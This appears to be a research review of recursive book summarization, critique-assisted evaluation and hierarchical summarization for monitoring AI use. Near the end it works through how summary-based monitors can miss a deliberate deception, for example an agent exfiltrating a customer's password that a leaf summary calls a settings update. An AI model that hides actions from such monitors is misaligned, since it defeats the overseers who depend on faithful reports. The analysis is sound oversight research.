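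Most models skipped more chapters than the human writers did, partly because they wrote less. GPT 5.4 wrote more than the humans and skipped fewer. The human summaries drew fairly evenly on the whole story, while most models' summaries drew much more heavily on the final part, although the average position of the material they used differed by only about 3% of a novel's length.

Giving the models the text helped in other ways. When they had only the title and author, 23% of their sentences matched no chapter, and some of these were invented. With the text, only 5% matched no chapter, and the sentences followed the order of the story more closely. But the models emphasized endings more with the text than without it, so this emphasis seems to come from how they process a long input rather than from what they remember about famous books.

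Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. They measured its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input as it writes. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, 86% or 95% of the model's sentences, depending on the prompt, described the chapter that received the most attention. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this fell to 25% and 33%. A longer book has more wrong chapters, so some decline would be expected anyway, and four novels are too few for a firm conclusion.

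*Attention Flows* uses Wikipedia as its human standard, and Wikipedia's editors have their own habits. A sentence can also match the right chapter and still misreport it. The paper includes no summaries made by merging summaries of shorter sections, so it doesn't show whether merging would give the middle of a novel more space.

### Themes survive better than details

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested how much detail a model can report from a whole book. They divided 16 novels, most of them published after January 2025, into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the facts in each chunk at three levels: a central theme, the ideas or events supporting it, and specific details. It then wrote questions about each chunk, 814 in all. Models received the entire book, 101,000 tokens on average,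 and answered each question with a short summary.

When answering questions about the story, six models included 77% to 95% of the themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting points, and 15% to 38% of the details. For questions about deeper meaning, the results were similar for themes but lower for details, at 11% to 27%. Recall also dropped for chunks in the middle of the book, most sharply for details.

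A summary has to leave details out, so low recall doesn't prove that a model missed them. But longer answers didn't include noticeably more of the listed facts, which suggests that lack of space wasn't the main problem. Having the whole book in the context window did not solve the old problem of lost details for these 2024 models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though newer ones may do better.

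### The tree against a single pass

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest direct comparison. Models summarized 128,000-token book texts either in one pass or in chunks whose summaries were then merged in one step. With Llama 3.1 70B, the single pass scored 19 on ROUGE. Splitting the text into 8,000-token chunks raised this to 28, and most other chunk sizes also beat the single pass. With GPT-4o-mini, the best chunk size scored 15 and the single pass scored 13, but several chunk sizes did worse than the single pass.

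Xu and colleagues explain the trade-off by dividing the quality that survives into three factors:

```
ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model
```

Here ρ_system is the score of the split method as a share of the ideal score. ρ_task is the share that would remain possible after splitting if the work on every chunk were perfect. It is low when the meaning of one chunk depends on another, for example when one chunk contains a request for someone's hand and only another shows that the request is for a dance. ρ_merge covers losses from imperfect merging, and ρ_model covers mistakes in the chunk summaries. If each of these three factors is 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score.

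A single pass avoids the first two losses, but the model may get worse as the input grows. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting the text must lose less beyond some length if the loss from a single pass (the negative logarithm of the share the model keeps) grows faster than the length of the text, while the loss from splitting grows only in proportion to it. The proof doesn't determine that length, and a better model could raise it beyond the length of any novel.

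Splitting the text also makes models much less accurate on some tasks. When Llama had to name a character whose name was missing from a long script, it was right 18% of the time in a single pass and 4% with 1,000-token chunks. Summarizing a novel also involves a lot of keeping track of who is who, and getting this right raises ROUGE scores only slightly.

*NexusSum* compares single-prompt and multi-stage summarization on movie scripts averaging 40,000 tokens, which fit in the model's context window. With a single prompt, Mistral Large had a BERTScore of 54.8. Rewriting the dialogue as prose before summarizing raised the score to 57.3, and then summarizing the script in groups of eight scenes raised it to 62.1. *NexusSum* reports a much larger lead on novels, 70.7 to 46.4, but this is weaker evidence because the single-pass score comes from an earlier study and the average novel was too long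 for the window. *NexusSum* also adjusts the length of its summaries to suit each benchmark, which can raise scores based on similarity to a reference summary.

*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) uses a newer model and three benchmarks, including BookSum. Its baselines include single prompts to GPT-5 and a merging system called HM-SR. But HM-SR also has agents that refine the merged summaries, so comparing it with GPT-5 wouldn't isolate the effect of the tree.

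No published test appears to have had a leading 2026 model summarize the same new novels both in pieces and whole, with people who had read the novels judging the results. The older experiments favor splitting, but mostly on scores for similarity to a reference summary, and they used models that handled long inputs less well, so they don't show which method readers would prefer today.

### Why a supervisor may still split the book

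A model with a large enough context window doesn't need a novel to be split, but a supervisor who has no time to read the novel still does in order to check the summary. A summary written in a single pass has no intermediate summaries that the supervisor could use to trace a claim back to its passage. The model could cite passages instead, but Ou and Lapata found that Llama had difficulty citing accurately.

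Automatic checkers also do better with shorter texts. Deng and colleagues had three experts judge whether sentences from the summaries were true, then tested two checking methods that used GPT-4o. Checking against the whole book matched the experts' judgments 52.9% of the time and cost $10.50, while checking against only the relevant 4,000-token chunk matched them 91.6% of the time and cost $0.53. The methods differed in other ways, so the length of the text may not account for the entire gain. The relevant chunk was also known in advance, because each question came from a particular chunk, whereas someone checking a summary of a whole novel has to find the right passage first.

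Paid online workers agreed with the experts only 67.8% of the time, even when they received the same short chunks and three of them voted on each sentence.

Small errors can also add up when a checker works piece by piece. *LongNovel* tested a method that divides a summary into short pieces, finds a matching passage for each, and accepts the summary only if every piece passes. On texts of 100,000 tokens, the method barely changed GPT-5.2-chat's accuracy, from 74% to 75%, but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of accurate pieces, only 36% of fully accurate 20-piece summaries will pass (0.95²⁰).

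## What the work shows about overseeing long inputs

Wu and colleagues concluded that their method "can be a practical approach to scalable oversight" for difficult tasks with long documents. Their conclusion depends on two premises:

- People can judge each small step well.
- If every step is good, the whole result is good.

If both hold, the number of human labels needed to train a model grows at most with the number of levels in the tree, not with the length of the input. By contrast, someone who judges a summary by reading the source needs about 12 hours for a novel and 120 hours for a text ten times as long.

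### Ten times the length, one more level

Suppose that the model merges ten summaries at a time. A text with N leaf passages then needs this many levels, counting the leaves:

```
levels = 1 + ⌈log₁₀ N⌉
```

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The table below assumes passages of 450 words, about the length of a leaf passage in the book project, and an invented budget of 10,000 labels per level.

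| Leaf passages | Words in the text | Levels | Tasks in the tree | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45,000 | 3 | 111 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 450,000 | 4 | 1,111 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 million | 5 | 11,111 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 45 million | 6 | 111,111 | 60,000 |

The longest text has a thousand times as many words as the shortest but needs only twice as many labels. Dynamically Typed counted 72 summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* at the first level, 7 at the second, and 1 at the third. A play ten times as long would start with about 720 summaries and need one more level. The model's work still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

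If a model that learns to merge summaries at height 1 can also merge them at greater heights, longer texts need no additional labels. In this example, 20,000 labels would be enough for a text of any length, half for leaves and half for merging.

Longer texts require more reliable steps. For a statement to have a 95% chance of surviving every level unchanged, each step can fail at most 1.7% of the time in a three-level tree and 0.85% of the time in a six-level tree. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate at each level is below ε, a team has to check about 3/ε steps per level without finding a failure. That comes to about 530 checks for the three-level tree and 2,100 for the six-level one, a fourfold increase for a text a thousand times as long. The calculation assumes that failures occur at random and that the people checking never miss one.

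### Judging a single step

The project showed that people can judge individual summarization steps well enough to train a model. Reinforcement learning probably would not have improved the 175-billion-parameter model if the labelers' choices had been mostly noise.

Training can work even when labelers make many mistakes. If they pick the better of two summaries three times out of four, their errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But someone who relies on a single such verdict about an important document will be misled one time in four.

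Summaries are also an easy case because, as Wu and colleagues point out, deciding what makes a good one is fairly straightforward, while people may disagree about what a model should do in more complex tasks. Some tasks require expertise, such as summarizing an entire subfield of science, which is one of their examples. Dividing the papers into short passages would reduce the reading for each judgment, but a labeler without the right training still couldn't tell whether a result was sound.

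### From good steps to a good whole

The evidence is weaker for the premise that good steps produce a good whole. Ratings are lower for whole books than for single tasks, partly because small errors add up, and better models would reduce those errors.

The remaining problems are harder to fix, because each step can meet the labelers' standard even when the final summary is wrong. The false car crash in *Harry Potter* and the marriage that fails through 40 cold remarks are examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the task assumes its parts can be completed independently, which may not be true of books.

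How much the lost detail matters depends on what the summary is for. The team got more correct answers from the tree of summaries when they put a specific question into every prompt, so a supervisor with a particular concern may lose less by telling the model what to look for.

### Do labels stop growing?

The first-subtree models succeeded without training labels above height 1, which supports the strongest version of the claim that the number of labels needed grows slowly or not at all as texts get longer. However, the team did not vary the length of the books to see how many labels a given level of quality required, and most of the novels produced trees of the same height. The claim therefore rests mainly on the structure of the method, with one experiment in its favor. It is also about the amount of labeling needed for training, so it doesn't imply that the summary of a very long text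 will be as good as the summary of a short one.

### Judging against the book itself

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a different design that they found appealing. At every level, the labeler would judge how well a summary covered the corresponding part of the book. The lower-level summaries would serve as notes from an assistant, and both the labeler and the model could open the original text when needed. In the actual project, labelers had to treat the lower-level summaries as if they were the book.

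In the invented example of Anna and Tom's boat, a labeler who could read the original passage would choose the correct summary over the one that repeated the mistake in the leaf summary. Training could then teach the model to check the book too, instead of rewarding it for repeating an error.

The alternative would also change what the reward measures. Under the project's rules, the reward for a final summary measured only how well the model combined a few summaries into one in the last step. In the alternative, the reward model at depth 0 would predict how good the text was as a summary of the book, which Wu and colleagues call the "true" reward.

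This is closer to the oversight people need. An investigator who receives a report on a long record wants to know whether the report is accurate, and its agreement with an assistant's notes is only partial evidence of that. It is also closer to recursive reward modeling, in which helpers assist a person in judging the real task. Wu and colleagues cite an example from Fan and colleagues (2020), who used models to find evidence about factual claims so that people could check the claims faster and more accurately.

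Access to the source would have helped most when the lower-level summaries were confusing or contradictory. A labeler who read that Gifty's brother Buzz died of an overdose, and then that Nana did too, could have looked up both passages to check whether Buzz and Nana were the same person. If the model could also answer questions, the labeler could have asked how many brothers Gifty had.

The team gave three reasons for not using this design: the short context window, more complicated infrastructure, and a harder task for labelers. The window was a serious obstacle because a height 1 task can cover 7,800 tokens of the book, almost four times what the model could read at once, and a height 2 task can cover about 62,000. The model would have needed a way to find the right passage before reading it.

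Letting labelers read passages from the book might have added only a modest amount of time. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, so reading two would have added five minutes to a task of 10 to 15 minutes. With today's longer context windows, the model could consult the book too, and the summaries would still help the labeler decide where to look.

### A debate about the project's purpose

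A reader on an online forum wrote that the paper seemed more interesting as capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more, than as alignment research. The reader had assumed that the usual incentives for capabilities research motivated the paper.

A project member said the main motivation was to run a first experiment in recursive oversight. The important point for alignment was that the amount of human data did not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grew logarithmically. Developers will need methods like this for tasks where people can't feasibly produce or evaluate even one complete training example.

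The project member also accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that getting a model with a 2,048-token window to summarize a book was more about capabilities than alignment, and that a better exercise in oversight would use the longest input the model could handle. That exercise would probably need models with longer windows than GPT-3's to make the decompositions interesting. They also expected the method to produce worse summaries than end-to-end training, and thought in hindsight that the team should probably have started with more complicated decompositions.

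The method's creators developed it even though they expect it to perform worse than end-to-end training. The project member's reason was that end-to-end training needs a signal for the whole task, which people can't supply once the task is too large. Without good ways to decompose the task, developers would have to rely on whatever they could measure at the end. If an AI system proposed a plan too large for anyone to understand, people couldn't judge it before running it. They could only check how well it scored afterward, when a harmful plan may already have done damage.

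Recursive oversight has to be competitive, since developers have less reason to use it if it makes their systems much worse. A project member called the book work a good first baseline for studying this problem. But the team never trained an end-to-end model on books, so the size of the performance gap between the two approaches in 2021 is unknown.

The reader accepted the connection to oversight but thought supervising AI systems through their plans would be harder, perhaps more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages in random order.

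Paul Christiano, who helped manage the book project, responded to a broader version of the criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had hoped to build a first version of iterated amplification with language models around the end of 2018. But amplification, like other advanced proposals, trains models on expensive human judgments, so ordinary training on human feedback had to work first. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

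A commenter on the post disagreed, saying that human feedback accounted for most of ChatGPT's success and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an investment of around $10 billion. Christiano replied that training the model on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it was easy to use and showed people how far language models had come. This dispute concerns human feedback in general. OpenAI never released the book model, so any contribution it made to capabilities would have come through the published method or OpenAI's own later work.

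Christiano also wrote that research on human feedback doesn't automatically count as alignment research and should address an important failure. He was especially interested in training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the results and have no other feedback on the whole task. The book project only partly fits this description because people could read the books and judge the final summaries.

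### What the project did not test

The project did not compare people who had a model's help with people who didn't. OpenAI described the chapter summaries as a way to save evaluators time, but that helps only if the evaluators still judge the summaries correctly. The team already had ratings from people who had read the 2020 books, which were a good standard for testing this. It could have asked other labelers to rate the same summaries using only the lower levels of the tree and measured how often they agreed with the readers, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

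"Recursive Summarization of Entire Books with Human Feedback" doesn't test a model that misleads on purpose. Suppose an AI agent's activity log has 200 sections, and one records the agent copying a customer's password to an outside server. If that section's leaf summary describes this only as a settings update, every higher-level summary can be faithful to its input and still omit the theft. A supervisor who checks ten leaf summaries at random has a 5% chance of including that one. Checking a sample works better for common, accidental mistakes than for a single deliberate one.

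Finally, the method depends on a novel's fixed order to supply the earlier context for each passage. A large codebase or a collection of scientific papers has no single correct reading order, and two parts that affect each other may be far apart. Someone has to decide which parts to examine together. In the book project, a simple program made that choice.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

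OpenAI's next study of this kind, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), did compare judges with and without help. The researchers trained models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary. Wu, Ouyang and Leike from the book project also worked on it.

Labelers received a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary written in answer. In one example from the dataset, the question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet, hardworking king. The summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. (The last line of the story addresses the king as "Minecraft Steve".)

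Each question had three answers. A model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. For each answer, one person looked for flaws alone and another did so with eight critiques from the model, with any duplicates removed. People who saw the critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it. Six different labelers checked the answers to each question, and none had seen the passage before.

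| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Model answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Critiques of misleading answers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Overall, labelers found about 50% more flaws with help. To check whether labelers were accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading answers to judge the critiques, and the share they considered valid hardly changed. The 18-point improvement in finding deliberate flaws is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the two percentages each have a standard error of about 5 points. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, though labelers also found more major and critical ones.

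People working without critiques missed almost three-quarters of the deliberate flaws, which raises doubts about how well people judge even a single step. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long and would take about 9 to 16 minutes to read at the speed of the book project's labelers. The flaws were meant to be hard to find, and labelers were told to read only as much as they needed, so ordinary mistakes would probably be easier to catch with 600-token passages. But the book project's labelers also worked without critiques, and they very likely approved some false leaf summaries.

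Even with the model's help, labelers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Their task was also to find flaws, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on people choosing between two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They did not train a summarizer on judgments people made with the model's help, so the study doesn't show whether critiques would lead to better models.

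The models could also sometimes detect that an answer was flawed but not write a critique identifying the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A supervisor therefore can't assume a summary is sound just because the model produces no useful critique of it.

Other results were more encouraging. Flaws in larger models' summaries were harder to find, but larger models were also better at critiquing their own work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that critique-writing improved more with scale than summary-writing did. Saunders and colleagues saw a less consistent pattern on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetizing words. They had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the summarizer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

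OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) presents the book summaries and the critiques as parts of one program, in which models help people evaluate work too difficult to judge directly. A third model browsed the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts. The long-term plan was for AI systems to do most alignment research while people reviewed it, on the assumption that evaluating research is substantially easier than producing it.

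The critique study gives only limited support to that assumption. People could judge summaries much better with help, but they still often overlooked flaws in texts far simpler than a research paper. OpenAI also warned that using AI to help evaluate could amplify small biases or weaknesses in the assistant. The book project had a version of this problem, because labelers had to accept lower-level summaries even when they were false.

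### Summaries of summaries for monitoring AI

AI agents have made this kind of oversight a practical problem, because they can produce records much longer than a person wants to read. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave the example of deciding whether a person came to harm during a long series of an agent's actions. At the time, developers could pay people to answer such questions, but he expected this to stop working eventually.

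*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries of summaries to look for misuse of a feature, released in October 2024, that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Some misuse is visible only in the overall pattern of requests. A request to click a button on a website may be an ordinary software test, but thousands of them may come from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

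A model first summarizes each interaction, which can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the user's overall activity. It also assigns a level of potential harm and cites representative interactions, so a human reviewer can decide which cases to examine and check the original records.

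This is closer to the design in Wu and colleagues' appendix than to the one they used. The reviewer has to decide whether the user did something harmful, and the summaries help locate the evidence. The model is also told what to look for, which should keep it from discarding small details that matter only in combination. It can also flag dangers outside its instructions. In one case, it reported attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically mentioned.

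Anthropic's system also uses a much flatter tree of summaries. It merges hundreds at a time, while the book project merged about ten, so two levels can cover tens of millions of tokens. There are fewer steps at which a fact can be lost, but each step has to compress the text far more. The book project shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10 per step, while Anthropic's system shortens the longest interactions by a factor of several hundred or more.

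Anthropic staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the original records. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These are good results, but a summary could have minor deficiencies and still pass. If 4% are not accurate enough, a report based on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 such summaries. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, so current models may do better.

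The reports on overall activity were harder to evaluate because they involve broader inferences. When reviewers agreed that a report suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but give no error rate. This procedure is good at catching reports that wrongly suggest a violation, but is less likely to catch one that makes harmful activity look innocent, because the reviewer has no reason to open the records. Anthropic also ran separate programs that checked individual interactions and could catch some of these cases.

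The study measured the quality of the summaries, but it didn't compare reviewers who had them with reviewers who worked from the records alone. It also monitored human users, and Anthropic kept the summarizer's exact instructions secret because some of those users might try to manipulate it. Monitoring an AI agent that hides its actions would be a different test, particularly if the same model also wrote the summaries. Using a separate summarizer at least avoids relying on the agent's own account of its work, which may be unfaithful.
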